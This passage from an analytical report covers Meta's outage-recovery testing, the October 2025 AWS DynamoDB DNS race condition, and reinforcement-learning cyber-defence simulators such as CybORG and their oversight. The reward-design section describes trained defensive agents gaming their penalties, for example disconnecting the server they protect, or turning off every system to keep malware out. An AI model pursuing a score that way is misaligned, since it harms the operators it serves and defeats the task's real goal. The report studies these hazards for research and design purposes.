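Meta's later safeguards, mainly for data-centre networks, include upgrading devices in small groups. In an example from Meta (2024), the software halts an upgrade if more than 5% of the devices in a group fail their health checks. One check tests whether a device still responds over its out-of-band connection, so engineers can discover a broken backup path before they need it. Meta also started a programme to control large changes because engineers could make them in various ways, some of them poorly protected.

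### Practising recovery with everything else broken

Better checks make a total outage less likely, but engineers still need a way to regain access when one happens. Meta (2022) describes BellJar, a test environment in which nothing works except the basic operating system. A team lists the few services it assumes will be available, then runs its recovery steps on empty machines to see whether the system comes back with only those services. Teams can repeat the test for every new version of their software to catch dependencies that an ordinary update might add without anyone noticing.

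The tests revealed several such dependencies. Authorisation checks had made some emergency tools depend on Meta's web front end, so the tools might not have worked if the website was down. Engineers also tended to forget that DNS is a remote service that can fail, and Meta has been changing many of its tools to accept numerical addresses instead of names.

After the 2021 outage, some at Meta wanted to host monitoring with an outside company so that it would survive a failure of Meta's own network. Meta decided against moving everything because of the cost. It also rejected a smaller backup system, partly because engineers would be unfamiliar with it and so less effective in an emergency. That concern is fair, but on 4 October an unfamiliar display would probably have been better than none. Meta instead worked to make its own monitoring more resilient. About once a month, it now shifts each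 monitoring system out of a region to test the system's spare capacity. Because software picks the day and carries out the exercise, it tests the equipment more than the staff.

*(Almost) Fail & Tell* (Lopreiato, Iyengar and colleagues, 2026) describes a later failure caused by a bug in the scheduler, the software that starts and stops programs in a data centre. The scheduler wrongly shut down running programs, including a data store it depended on. Engineers could not undo the update in the normal way because that also required the scheduler. Amazon Web Services' address automation was similarly unable to repair itself in October 2025.

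This time the update damaged only one data centre because Meta was introducing it in stages. Engineers could still reach the controls for moving users elsewhere, so most people noticed only a short outage. The engineers then used emergency tools from the BellJar project to start the scheduler with the faulty code switched off. Meta has since made recovery drills mandatory for the team, because major outages are so rare that engineers would otherwise seldom use these tools.

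## Amazon Web Services, October 2025: address automation that could not repair itself

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power, storage and databases to other companies. Late on 19 October 2025, software that manages network addresses for its DynamoDB database left the database's main address in the Northern Virginia region empty. Programs could no longer open new connections to DynamoDB, and many other AWS services failed because they depend on it. Gergely reported that week in *What caused the large AWS outage?* that the messaging app Signal stopped working and that Slack and Zoom had problems. Unlike Facebook's engineers in 2021, AWS's engineers could still reach their systems, but many of their repair tools relied on the software that had just failed.

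AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) is the main account of the outage. Craig Howard, an engineer on the DynamoDB team, gave more detail in a conference talk, and Kazuya published a machine-made transcript of it in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. Both accounts come from inside the company, and outsiders cannot check most of what they describe.

### The Planner and the Enactors

DynamoDB has hundreds of load balancers in each region, which spread incoming requests over many servers. DNS directs each customer to one of these load balancers. The best mix changes as AWS adds servers, equipment fails and traffic moves, so two programs keep the DNS records up to date.

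The DNS Planner reads the health and capacity of the load balancers. Howard said it may also use traffic measurements and the types of server in use. It then writes a plan, a text file that lists the load balancers and the weight that determines each one's share of requests. The Planner cannot change DNS itself.

The DNS Enactor carries out the plans. It creates a new set of records in Route 53, AWS's DNS service, and points the customers' address at the new set. AWS runs three Enactors in each region, each in a separate group of data centres. They do the same work independently, so the other two can continue if one fails. Engineers also made the Enactor depend on as few other services as possible, because they expected to need it during large outages.

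Operators can ask the Planner for a change, such as sending less traffic to one place, but most requests now come from other software. Nobody approves individual plans, so the engineers are on the loop at most. The Planner and the Enactors are conventional programs, unlike Kiro, the Amazon agent involved in an incident two months later.

### How an old plan replaced a new one

The outage began with a race condition, a flaw in which the result depends on which of two processes finishes first. An example with invented numbers shows how it works.

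Suppose plan 100 is in force. Enactor A picks up plan 101, checks that it is newer than plan 100, and starts applying it to DynamoDB's addresses one by one. It gets stuck partway through. Meanwhile, the Planner writes dozens more plans, and Enactor B quickly applies plan 150 to every address. B then starts a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it applied, say everything before plan 130. At the same time, A finally reaches the main address and replaces plan 150 with plan 101. The clean-up then deletes plan 101. The main address now points to a plan that no longer exists, so a customer who looks it up gets no answer.

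Enactor A checked the age of its plan only once, before it started. The result was correct then but stale by the time A acted on it, so a more accurate measurement would not have helped.

If A had repeated the check just before writing to the main address, it would have compared 101 with 150 and stopped. Even then, B could have written its plan between A's second check and A's write. To close that gap, the check and the write have to be a single step. Route 53 can do this because it accepts a batch of changes that either all succeed or all fail. If a batch includes deleting a record whose contents have changed, Route 53 rejects the whole batch. The Enactors already used this feature to coordinate their work, and they could probably also have used it to check the plan number.

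The summary did not explain why one Enactor was so slow. When Gergely asked, Howard said that an Enactor has to lock an address before changing it, so that only one Enactor changes it at a time. If the lock is taken, the Enactor waits and tries again. Usually the delays are spread fairly evenly, but that night one Enactor failed to get the lock several times in a row. The engineers had known that a slightly old plan could replace a newer one, and they accepted this because the next update would correct it. They had not considered a plan so old that the clean-up would delete it.

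In *Cloud Outages, Fast and Slow*, Gupta (2025), a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, blames the outage on the assumption that a program will run fast enough to need no protection against other programs working at the same time. He says students learn to avoid this mistake in a basic distributed systems course. His slides predate Howard's talk, which shows that the Enactors did have some protection. The lock controlled which Enactor could write, but not how old its plan could be.

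After the outage, AWS built a mathematical model of the system, which software can use to check the possible sequences of events for forbidden results. The model showed that the original design was sound and that later code changes had introduced the race. Surfing Complexity's *AWS re:Invent talk on their Oct 25 incident* (2025) points out that a model made at the design stage would therefore have missed it. To catch the race, engineers would have had to compare the model with the code again after each change.

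### Why none of the Enactors could repair the address

The outage from the empty address could have been short, because the Planner was still writing plans and the next one should soon have filled the address again. Howard said that a feature engineers had added to make recovery easier prevented this.

Whenever an Enactor installs a new plan, it also updates a rollback record, which points to the previous plan so that an operator can return to it quickly. The Enactor makes both changes in one batch, so both fail if either does. After the clean-up deleted the current plan, the rollback record had nothing to point to. The code could not handle this, so every attempt to install a new plan failed.

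All three Enactors had this problem. Running three copies in different places protects against a broken machine or a power cut, but the copies share the same code and bugs. Surfing Complexity lists five features that combined to cause the failure: the multiple Enactors, the lock, the clean-up, the all-or-nothing batches and the rollback record. AWS had added all of them to make the system more reliable or easier to understand.

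As with Facebook's name servers, human approval would probably not have prevented the outage, because each action looked reasonable on its own. An engineer could have seen the danger only from the timing of the two Enactors' actions.

### The response

The table lists the main events in Pacific time. The shutdown at 5:38 AM comes from Howard's talk and the other times from AWS.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
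| 11:48 PM, 19 October | DynamoDB's main address becomes empty |
| 12:38 AM, 20 October | Engineers identify the DNS records as the source |
| 1:15 AM | Temporary fixes bring back some internal services and tools |
| 2:25 AM | Engineers finish restoring the DNS records |
| 4:14 AM | Engineers limit incoming work and start restarting the system that manages server leases |
| 5:28 AM | That system has renewed all its leases |
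| 5:38 AM | Engineers finish switching off the DNS automation in every region |
| 9:36 AM | Engineers switch off automatic failover for load balancers |
| 1:50 PM | Launches of new virtual servers return to normal |
| 2:09 PM | Engineers switch automatic failover back on |
| 2:20 PM | The event ends, by AWS's count |

The engineers took 50 minutes to find the source. Howard said that hundreds of alarms went off for his team alone, and one of them pointed directly at the cause. Finding that alarm among the others took about 15 minutes. After past outages, teams had often added another alarm, which helps when a similar small fault occurs but makes a large outage harder to understand.

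The information available to the engineers was also hard to read. The system named each plan with a long string of random characters instead of a number, which made no difference to the software but slowed down tired people trying to work out which plan came first. Engineers had added lines to the logs over the years for various purposes, so the logs did not clearly show what had happened in what order. Howard advised designers to think about what people will see when they debug a system during an outage.

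The team had practised for DNS updates stopping, but much of its tooling relied on the Enactor for recovery. The engineers repaired some internal tools and then installed a working set of records. Customers still had to wait up to 15 minutes to reconnect because DNS resolvers had stored the empty answer.

The outage also affected the people who run AWS customers' systems. Some could not sign in to the AWS management console until 1:25 AM, and customers could not open support cases until 2:40 AM. The support site had switched to another region as planned, but a system that supplies account information was returning invalid responses, which caused the site to block legitimate users. AWS had designed the site to bypass that system if it failed to respond, but not if it returned invalid responses.

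### A backlog that prevented its own recovery

EC2 is the AWS service that rents out virtual servers. A program called DropletWorkflow Manager keeps a lease on each physical server that runs them, and renews it by checking the server's state every few minutes. The checks depend on DynamoDB, so they began to fail when its address disappeared. Virtual servers already running were unaffected, but AWS could not start new ones on a physical server whose lease had lapsed.

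When DynamoDB recovered at 2:25 AM, the manager tried to renew leases across the whole region. There were so many that attempts expired before it could complete them, and it then queued new ones. AWS calls this congestive collapse. For example, if a system handles 1,000 requests a minute, each request expires after ten minutes, and 50,000 are waiting, most will expire before the system reaches them. If each expired request leads to another, the queue may never shrink.

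AWS had no established procedure for recovering from this. The engineers tried several remedies cautiously because a mistake could have made things worse. At 4:14 AM they began limiting incoming work and restarting selected machines that ran the manager. The restarts emptied the queues, and the limits kept them from filling up again. The manager had renewed all its leases by 5:28 AM, about three hours after DynamoDB recovered.

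A different system, which sends network settings to each new virtual server, then also had hours of delayed updates to process. Customers could start new servers, but many of them could not communicate properly. Engineers reduced the load on this system too, and delays returned to normal at 10:36 AM. They then gradually removed the limits on new requests.

Surfing Complexity's *Quick thoughts on the recent AWS outage* (2025) argues that engineers will always have to improvise in large outages, because there are no procedures for failures that nobody imagined. It recommends investing in operators' expertise and in general-purpose controls, such as spare capacity and switches that turn functions off. This is good advice, but the lease failure was partly foreseeable. Gupta describes an AWS outage in 2011 in which many storage volumes lost contact with their backup copies and all tried to make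 new ones at once. This used up the network's capacity, and the engineers' first fix did not stop the problem. AWS could have tested what happens when every lease needs renewal at once, and it has since said it is building tests of the recovery process.

### Health checks that removed healthy equipment

The delayed network settings caused a further failure in the Network Load Balancer, a service that AWS customers use to spread traffic across their own servers. A separate program tests the load balancers and the servers behind them, and removes any that fail the tests. This protects customers as long as only broken equipment fails.

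On the morning of 20 October, new virtual servers were entering service before their network settings had arrived. This made them fail some tests, even though they and the load balancers in front of them were healthy. A server might pass the next test and then fail again, so the testing program repeatedly removed equipment from DNS and put it back. This extra work delayed the tests, and the delays triggered automatic failover, which took the load balancers' capacity in whole data-centre zones out of service. Some customers then had too little capacity for their traffic.

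AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 AM. At 9:36 AM, engineers switched off automatic failover and brought all the healthy equipment back into service, which resolved the connection errors. The engineers could interpret the failed tests differently from the program because they knew that other parts of the network were recovering from an outage, and the program had no rule for taking this into account. Still, their decision came more than two and a half hours after the alarm. Surfing Complexity observes that a switch like this is useful only if the operators know when to use it.

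Failover stayed off until engineers restored it at 2:09 PM, so the software would not have automatically moved traffic away from a zone that really failed before then. The engineers accepted this risk because the automation was already doing harm, while a real zone failure was only a possibility.

### Freezing the addresses

The race condition could have occurred in any other AWS region, since every region used the same DNS system. The engineers did not yet know exactly how it happened, but they knew enough to switch off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide. They finished at 5:38 AM, about three hours after restoring DynamoDB in Northern Virginia. Without this step, a second region might have failed while they were still dealing with the first outage.

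Howard described the shutdown as freezing the world in place. The DNS records stayed as they were, and customers could still use them to reach DynamoDB. AWS could not add capacity in the usual way, but it plans DynamoDB's capacity weeks or months ahead, so additions could wait. A partial failure would have been harder to handle. If equipment works badly but still passes its health checks, someone has to change the DNS records to move traffic elsewhere, and engineers would have had to do this without the usual software.

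An off switch is therefore safest when the system can continue for a while in its last working state. The Planner and Enactors suit this well, because customers' requests do not pass through them. Engineers also need to know how long the frozen state will remain acceptable and what they must do by hand in the meantime. AWS had used a similar measure after an outage in December 2021, when it turned off automatic scaling of its internal network until it had corrected a fault, according to Last Week in AWS's *Lessons in Trust from US-EAST-1*.

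AWS has since switched the DNS automation back on. In its summary, it promised to fix the race condition and add protection against incorrect plans before doing so. Howard said that engineers had fixed and validated the code by 22 October, installed it in the first region by 24 October and had the automation running in every region by 28 October. The worldwide shutdown of the automation therefore lasted up to eight days.

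Engineers used Amazon Q, the company's AI assistant, to investigate the logs and check the repair. It found an anomaly at 11:49:33 PM. The failure had begun at 11:48, so the anomaly was an effect and not the cause, but finding it still narrowed the search. The assistant also compared the mathematical model with the code that had been running that night. Engineers then had to decide which of the differences it found were deliberate simplifications in the model and which had led to the race condition.

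### Limits on how fast software can act

For the Network Load Balancer, AWS said it would limit how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when failed health checks trigger failover. The limit reduces the damage from a false signal without requiring the software to recognise that the signal is false. Suppose a load balancer uses three zones and can remove only one. If health checks wrongly fail in all three, customers keep two-thirds of their capacity. But if two zones really break, one of them stays in service and some requests fail. When engineers set the limit, they have to weigh the risk of removing working zones against the risk of keeping broken ones in service.

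Limits on people's actions are useful too. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* (2017) describes how an engineer following an established procedure entered a command incorrectly and removed too many servers from the company's storage service. ITPro's *AWS blames human error and S3's gargantuan scale for outage* (2017) reports that AWS then changed the tool to remove servers more slowly and to block removals that would leave too few. Both limits apply whether or not the command is a mistake.

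The minimum is more relevant to the DynamoDB outage than the speed limit. The clean-up emptied the main address by deleting one plan, so slowing it down might only have delayed the outage. A rule that no customer-facing address may lose all its load balancers would have blocked the deletion. AWS does not say in its summary whether its new protections include such a rule. For EC2, it plans to limit incoming work according to the length of the queue, which should make a backlog like the one on 20 October less likely.

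Howard also discussed slowing down routine DNS changes. Most plans came from capacity changes or traffic shifts that could safely have taken hours. If the Planner had written fewer plans, he said, the race condition would never have come to light. AWS could send routine changes through a slow process and keep a fast one for emergencies. But engineers would then use the fast process so rarely that they could not be sure it would work when they needed it. Howard left the question open. Separately, AWS is dividing DynamoDB into smaller units, each with its own DNS management, so that a single bad update no longer affects a whole region.

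All these measures add software. Surfing Complexity warns that the new limit on failover is also automation and may interact with the rest in unexpected ways. AWS (2024) reported one such surprise in its Kinesis data service, where an automated management system behaved incorrectly because one group of machines had an unusual workload. Limits can still be useful, but engineers should test them under the same conditions as the automation they restrain, including a large recovery.

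### Whether people could manage the addresses instead

An obvious defense of the automation is that nobody could do this work by hand. According to AWS, services like DynamoDB maintain hundreds of thousands of DNS records. If an engineer needed one minute to check each of 200,000 records, checking them all once would take more than 3,300 hours, and many would have changed before she finished. People also make mistakes, as they did in the 2017 storage outage.

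The reliability record also supports the reply. InfoQ's *Race Condition in DynamoDB DNS System* quotes a consultant who put availability at 99.84% over the year to 25 October 2025 and 99.95% over five years. That is about 14 hours of downtime in one year and 22 hours in five, so this outage accounts for most of the total. Automation of this kind may prevent many small failures but cause a rare, very large one. An average does not show the difference between the two, and that difference matters to a company that can tolerate a few minutes' interruption but not a lost working day.

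The reply is convincing about routine updates, but less so as a defence of how AWS had prepared for the automation's failure. That night the engineers only had to install one working set of records and keep the software from changing it, not manage all the records by hand. They could have done this sooner with a recovery tool that did not need the Enactor and with plan names that a person could put in order.

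## Simulated cyber defence: what a trained agent sees and may do

AWS engineers wrote the rules that the Planner and the Enactors followed, so they could search the code for the fault. Many researchers in autonomous cyber defence use reinforcement learning instead of writing such rules. An agent tries actions, receives a number called a reward that rates each result, and gradually learns to choose actions that earn higher rewards. It makes many mistakes while learning, so it trains on a simulated network, known as a gym.

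CybORG, the Cyber Operations Research Gym, is a widely used training environment from Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group and the basis of a series of public competitions called the CAGE Challenges. The second challenge, from 2022, simulates a factory's network. An attacker already controls one user's computer and tries to reach the server that the factory's operations depend on. The defending agent has to stop the attacker and keep the network working. No human operator takes part, but the design shows what its makers expected such an agent to read and control, and what they counted as harm.

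### The network as a decision process

*On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) defines CAGE Challenge 2 as a partially observable decision process with six parts. Such a process is a mathematical description of a situation in which an agent acts repeatedly without seeing everything.

| Part | Meaning | In CAGE Challenge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Who acts | A defender and an attacker |
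| States | The true condition of the network | What access the attacker has to each of 13 machines |
| Actions | What each agent can choose | 145 options for the defender; the attacker's options grow with its access |
| Observations | What each agent sees | For the defender, four bits of data per machine |
| Transitions | How likely each next state is, given the current state and both agents' actions | An exploit usually gives the attacker limited access, but occasionally full control |
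| Rewards | The score after each step | Penalties for lost machines, restorations and disruption |

The 13 machines sit in three groups separated by firewalls. The first group has five machines belonging to ordinary users, the second has three servers and the defender's own machine, and the last has three operational machines and the operational server. To take over a machine, the attacker finds it, identifies the software it runs, exploits a weakness to get in, and then escalates to full control, called root access. With root access to the operational server, the attacker can start disrupting the factory.

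The defender's observation has two entries for each machine. One records whether the attacker has just scanned or exploited it, and the other records the attacker's level of access as none, limited, full control or unknown. The entries for the whole network total 52 bits. They do not show what a machine is being used for or whether a technician is working on it.

"Partially observable" may also overstate the defender's uncertainty. *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense* (Oesch, Austria and colleagues, 2024) points out that by default CybORG always shows the defender what the attacker did. Simulated users in the scenario do add some noise by setting off false alarms (*Beyond CAGE*, 2022). A real security team gets false alarms too, but it also misses many of the attacker's actions.

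At each step the defender picks one action. It can do nothing, monitor the whole network, or analyse one machine closely. It can also set up one of several decoys, which are fake services that waste the attacker's time. "Remove" throws out an attacker who has only limited access. "Restore" returns a machine to a known good state and works even if the attacker has root access, but it disrupts whatever the machine was doing. Doing nothing and monitoring need no target, while each of the other eleven types of action can target any of 13 machines, so there are 145 possible actions.

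### When a machine is worth restoring

The defender starts each step with a score of zero and can only lose points. Kiely and colleagues give the reward for one step as:

R = −0.1 × (H − 1) − S − B − 10 × M

H is the number of ordinary machines under the attacker's full control. The formula subtracts one because the defender can never remove the attacker from its first machine. S is the number of servers under full control, B is 1 if the defender restored a machine in that step, and M is 1 if the attacker disrupted the operational server. The agent learns to maximise the total over an episode of 30, 50 or 100 steps.

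Suppose the attacker takes full control of a user's computer and does nothing more with it. The defender loses 0.1 points for each step the attacker stays and 1 point for restoring the computer, so restoring it is worthwhile only if that keeps the attacker out for more than ten steps. In a 30-step episode, a defender who finds the attacker at step 25 can save at most 0.6 points and does better to ignore the intrusion. But the attacker may also use the computer to reach a server. If restoring the computer delays this by two steps, it saves 2 points, which is more than the 1 point lost.

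The operational server is a simpler case. In this example, the attacker moves first in each step, and the table leaves out penalties for other machines.

| Step | If the defender does nothing | If the defender responds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The attacker gains full control: −1 | The attacker gains full control and the defender restores the server: −1 |
| 2 | The attacker disrupts the factory: −11 | The attacker breaks in again with limited access and the defender removes it: 0 |
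| 3 | The attacker disrupts the factory: −11 | The same again: 0 |
| Total | −23 | −1 |

Removing an attacker carries no penalty, but it works only before the attacker gains full control. The penalties therefore encourage the defender to detect intrusions early and to use restoration only for those it notices too late.

These few numbers serve the same purpose as the targets that carriers set at level 4, and mistakes in them have equally wide effects. For example, restoring any machine deducts 1 point, although a factory manager would probably mind an interruption to the operational server much more than one to a clerk's computer. The episode also ends at a fixed step, so an intruder found near the end hardly matters, whereas it would matter in a real factory, which opens again the next day.

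In a later competition, *CAGE Challenge 4*, the defenders lose points when a simulated user cannot work, including while a defender is restoring the user's machine. They lose more in areas that are critical to the current mission. These penalties are closer to what an operator cares about, although someone still has to choose how large each penalty is.

### Similar scores from different behaviour

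Competitors submitted eighteen agents to CAGE Challenge 2. Kiely and colleagues tested them against an attacker that knew the quickest route to the operational server, one that explored the network methodically, and one that did nothing. They ran each combination of attacker and episode length 1,000 times.

Almost all the agents scored a perfect zero against the idle attacker, which means they did not restore machines unnecessarily. Against the direct attacker, the best agent lost between 11 and 12 points on average over 100 steps, and the weakest lost more than 50. The agents that did best overall usually contained several neural networks, each trained against one attacker, and a selector that identified the attacker and chose the matching network. This works well when there are only a few known attackers, but a real attacker may match none of them.

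The three leading agents scored about the same but behaved very differently. One analysed machines and removed the intruder before it could gain full control. The other two relied on decoys, which take the defender one step to set up but usually use up at least two of the attacker's steps. An operator who saw only the scores could not tell which actions to expect on her network. The researchers also warn that even similar proportions of actions do not prove that two agents follow the same strategy.

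### British experiments with simpler rewards

Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), of the Alan Turing Institute, asked in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* whether long lists of penalties produce good defenders. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and defence laboratory, Dstl, funded the research. The researchers compared CAGE 2's usual penalties with simpler rewards in a cleaned-up version of the challenge, training 25 agents with each reward and testing every agent in 1,000 episodes. The most successful reward gave one point for each step with no compromised machines and the attacker still among the users' computers.

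| Average per 100-step episode | Usual penalties | Simple reward |
|---|---|---|
| Restorations | 85.6 | 66.3 |
| Restorations in the middle group of machines | 57.4 | 3.0 |
| Times the attacker gained full control in the middle group | 21.8 | 1.3 |
| Times the attacker gained full control of the operational server | 8.1 | 0.3 |
| Disruptions of the operational server | 0.03 | 0.28 |

The agents with the simple reward restored fewer machines, even though their reward did not penalise restoring, and they mostly restored users' computers. They held the attacker near its starting point, which is what a network defender would usually want. They also let the attacker disrupt the operational server about nine times as often, though this was still rare.

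Bates and colleagues conclude that simple rewards produce more effective agents with lower risk, but their CAGE 2 results only partly support this. On average, 1.29 machines were compromised with the simple reward, slightly fewer than the 1.41 with the usual penalties. In the worst 5% of cases, the simple reward did worse, with about 3.1 machines compromised against 2.0. The evidence for lower risk comes mainly from Yawning Titan, a more abstract British gym where they tested networks of up to 50 machines.

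The agents trained with the usual penalties were also weak by the competition's standards. They lost one point for each restoration, or 86 points for 86 restorations, while the best competition entry lost about 12 points in total over the same number of steps against the same type of attacker. The researchers used standard training settings and did not search for better ones. Simple rewards may therefore have done better partly because they are easier to learn from, which is useful but does not show that the penalties describe the wrong goal.

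A simulated attacker might take a machine and lose it again within one step, and the usual score, which is based only on the state at the end of the step, would miss this. Simulators also tend to give the two sides fixed turns. When Bates and colleagues randomised the order in Yawning Titan, so that the attacker sometimes moved twice in a row, results were worse with every reward. The average number of compromised machines rose from 0.9 to 4.5 with their best reward, and from about 5.7 to 13.2 with the most complex penalties. Real attackers do not act in fixed turns, so scores from simulators that use them are probably too optimistic.

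### Patching and isolating machines

In CAGE 2, the defender could remove an attacker who had full control of a machine only by restoring the machine. The defender could not disconnect the machine from the network during an investigation. Tholl, Rivest and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations*, added this option because human defenders have it. They also removed the decoys, which they thought belonged in the network's permanent setup, and the separate monitoring action, which the simulator already performs after every step.

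"Isolate" blocks all traffic to and from a machine, and "Unisolate" reconnects it. Isolation doesn't remove the attacker's access, so the attack can continue if the defender reconnects the machine without cleaning it. "Patch" represents a software update and raises a machine's protection by 0.3, which gives an otherwise unpatched machine a 30% chance of resisting an attack. Each attack lowers the protection by 0.35, so a single attempt uses up one patch. The researchers chose this reduction to represent an attacker who learns about the target and to stop the defender from relying on patches alone. In reality, a patch that closes a weakness normally keeps it closed.

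The defender loses 0.2 points for isolating a user's computer, 0.4 for a machine in the middle group and 0.5 for one in the operational group. The researchers also moved the rewards to a scale from −2.5 to 2.5, so that a good step earns points instead of just avoiding a loss.

Tholl and colleagues first tried hundreds of training settings for two common learning methods. One of them, PPO, did clearly better, averaging about −48 against −108 for the other. They then trained an improved PPO agent in the original and extended versions of the simulator, and it learned about equally well in both. This shows that researchers can add realistic actions without making the task too hard to learn, but it does not show that isolation improves the defence. The agents in the first comparison also scored far below competition entries, which scored about −3 to −13 over a similar number of steps, although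 the conditions may have differed. Tholl and colleagues acknowledge that their short training runs may have ended too early.

The additions show that the original design gave little weight to reversibility. An operator can reconnect an isolated machine within moments, but restoring a machine may erase whatever its user saved since the last good copy. Isolation is therefore often the better first response to an uncertain alarm. Deployed products also use isolation, including Microsoft Defender, which can contain an attack before a person has reviewed it.

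Reward schemes differ widely in how heavily they penalise isolating a machine. Bates and colleagues list Yawning Titan's standard rewards, in which the penalty for isolation is ten times the penalty for restoration. Tholl and colleagues set the isolation penalty at no more than half the restoration penalty. An agent trained with Yawning Titan's rewards would tend to avoid isolation, while one trained with Tholl and colleagues' rewards might use it freely. Bates and colleagues found no clear justification for Yawning Titan's values.

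A low penalty for disconnecting a server can also lead an agent to cause the disruption it is meant to prevent. If the agent loses 0.5 points for disconnecting the operational server and 10 when an attacker disrupts it, the agent can score higher by disconnecting the server, even though the factory needs it. CSET gives an extreme example, in which an agent told only to keep malware off all systems turns them all off.

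### Whether these are the right actions to automate

Oesch and colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States raise a more basic objection, which adding actions does not answer. They argue that researchers have done little to find out whether the actions in these simulators would work in practice, or "if these are even the actions that we should be automating". For example, a security team's policies may forbid software from wiping a machine, and an agent whose main skill is restoration would then be of little use to that team.

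Agents may also learn to do what companies' existing tools already do, such as reading logs and raising alarms. Oesch and colleagues therefore replaced CybORG's usual observations with alerts from simulated detectors. Each detector has its own chance of detecting a given action by the attacker and can also raise false alarms. In a test with a perfect detector, the agent did better than with the original observations. This supports building on existing tools, but the test left out the main difficulty of relying on them, which is that real detectors miss attacks and raise false alarms.

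The researchers also tested what they considered realistic detection rates, such as 50% when the attacker adds a new user account and 5% when it opens a new session. The rates affected the agent's performance, and the researchers warn that an agent trained with the wrong ones may fail on a real network. For example, with a 5% detection rate, an agent that has learned that no alarm means no attacker would fail to respond to 19 out of 20 of the attacker's new sessions.

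They propose giving each agent a narrow job, such as one task within incident response. A team could then test, replace or remove each agent separately. This resembles HPE's permissions for individual repairs. Narrow jobs also help with training, since agents currently learn better when they have fewer actions to choose from. According to CSET, even the winner of CAGE 2 used only 36 actions.

The simulated actions could still be the right ones despite this objection. Isolation, at least, is already common in practice. But Tholl and colleagues chose their additions to match what operators can do. To learn what operators want to hand over to an agent, researchers would have to study security teams and their policies.

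### From thirteen machines to a real network

A trained agent also depends on its computer network staying the same size. If the factory adds one machine, the observation grows from 52 to 56 bits and the number of actions from 145 to 156. An ordinary neural network has a fixed number of inputs and outputs, so engineers would have to change it and usually train it again. Company networks change every day as people connect and disconnect laptops.

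In *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (2026), Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues at the Army Cyber Institute at West Point consider the gap between simulators and real networks the most pressing limitation of defensive agents. They want simulators to provide the partial, noisy and delayed information that real defenders get, and suggest neural networks that can handle a changing number of machines. Better simulators would need data from real networks, which companies and armed forces are often reluctant to share.

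None of this research has yet put a CAGE agent in charge of a working network. CSET found that no autonomous cyber defence system of this broad kind was in operational use, and Oesch and colleagues said the same of trained agents in 2024, as did Tholl and colleagues in 2025. The American defence research agency DARPA plans an exception in its CASTLE programme, which requires developers to show that their agents work on part of a real network after training in simulation. Oesch and colleagues caution that an agent that succeeded on one network would still not be easy to move to another organisation's.

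### People in the same games

Most of these experiments pit software against software, but Cleotilde Gonzalez and her colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University study how people defend networks. Tkacik (2021) reports in *Studying Human-Bot Teams* that Gonzalez was one of the researchers who won American defence funding in 2021 to study teams of people and bots. Such teams are common in cybersecurity, Tkacik reports, but not well understood.

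Prebot, Du and Gonzalez (2023) had people defend a network against simulated attackers in *Learning About Simulated Adversaries from Human Defenders using Interactive Cyber-Defense Games*. Du, Prebot and Gonzalez adapted a CybORG scenario for *Turing-like Experiment in a Cyber Defense Game* so that people and software could do the same task. The software was a model of human decision-making that relies on memories of similar situations, and they aimed to compare its choices and performance with those of human defenders.

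An agent that decides somewhat like a person might be easier for a human colleague to predict. But comparing people and software working separately cannot show how well they would work together, and Endsley and Kaber's results are a reason to test that directly.

*Bounded Reasoning* (2026) tests a limited form of cooperation in which software helps with analysis and a person always makes the final choice. Eighty people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, each played 40 rounds of a defence game on a network of six machines. All of them saw a map of possible attacks, the payoffs, and the result of each round. For half of them, the map also showed probabilities from a trained model.

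CAGE 2 would suit an experiment on operators who are on the loop instead. Researchers could show security analysts the agent's observations and next action, add some needless restorations, and measure how many the analysts stop in time. This is Ghanem's test with planted faults, and it could be run safely in a simulator.

### What an operator could supervise

CSET lists six requirements for a trustworthy autonomous defender. Two of them, adaptability and transferability, concern new threats and new networks, which these agents handle poorly. The other four directly concern oversight.

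Auditability means that people can later review what the agent did and why. The simulator records every action, so reviewing what the agent did is easy. Its reasons are harder to recover because they lie in the numerical weights of a neural network. The winning CAGE 2 agent had about 21,000 weights, which is tiny by modern standards but far too many for an analyst to read as an explanation. Dotterrer and colleagues describe methods that estimate which observations led to an action, and note that nobody has validated them in real defensive operations. Such a method might show that an alarm on one server led the agent to restore it, but not whether restoring it was a good idea.

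Observability means that operators get enough information to understand the situation and judge the system's performance. An operator could easily watch all 52 bits on a screen, but she would then have the same blind spots as the agent. To notice that the agent is about to wipe a computer that a technician is working on, she needs information the agent does not have. However, Dotterrer and colleagues cite research in which too much explanation overloaded people in high-risk work.

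Directability means that an operator can redirect or stop the agent. CAGE 2 has no such control, and none of the agent's 145 actions lets it ask a person. Engineers could add a stop button outside the agent, but redirecting the agent is harder because its priorities are set during training. Oesch and colleagues suggest adjustable rewards, so that one organisation could favour uninterrupted service and another secrecy without retraining the agent. For this to work, the agent would have to practise with many priorities during its initial training.

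Dotterrer and colleagues propose that the agent ask for help whenever it is unsure. PPO, the method most competitors used, gives each possible action a probability, so software could call an analyst when no action stands out. However, a high probability means only that training favoured the action. An agent facing an unfamiliar attack may still give one action a high probability, so engineers would have to test whether its mistakes tend to occur when no action stands out.

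The fourth requirement is security, which includes protecting the agent from theft and tampering. The attackers in CAGE 2 explore, break in and disrupt, but they have no action for deceiving the defender with false data. A good score is therefore no evidence that an agent can resist the manipulation that CSET warns of. If the agent runs on the machines it protects, an intruder may be able to copy and study it. Running it in a separate data centre avoids this, but gives attackers a connection to interfere with.

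Dotterrer and colleagues call the wider problem a "control deficit", meaning that agents' abilities are growing faster than people's means of managing them. They describe it as a vicious circle. Operators do not trust agents that are unreliable and hard to understand, so organisations put off using them. Without practical experience, policymakers cannot write good rules. Meanwhile, attackers adopt the same technology, which pressures defenders to use agents before they are ready. The analysis is informed opinion, based on a literature review and three months of weekly discussions among the institute's researchers, who also consulted some outside experts.

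The description fits CAGE agents fairly well, especially on opacity and missing experience. Partial autonomy makes the circle easier to break, and most of the people CSET consulted expected it to come before full autonomy. A company could let an agent recommend isolating office laptops, then allow it to isolate them for ten minutes at a time, and leave restoration to people. The company would learn how often the agent is wrong while its mistakes were still easy to undo.

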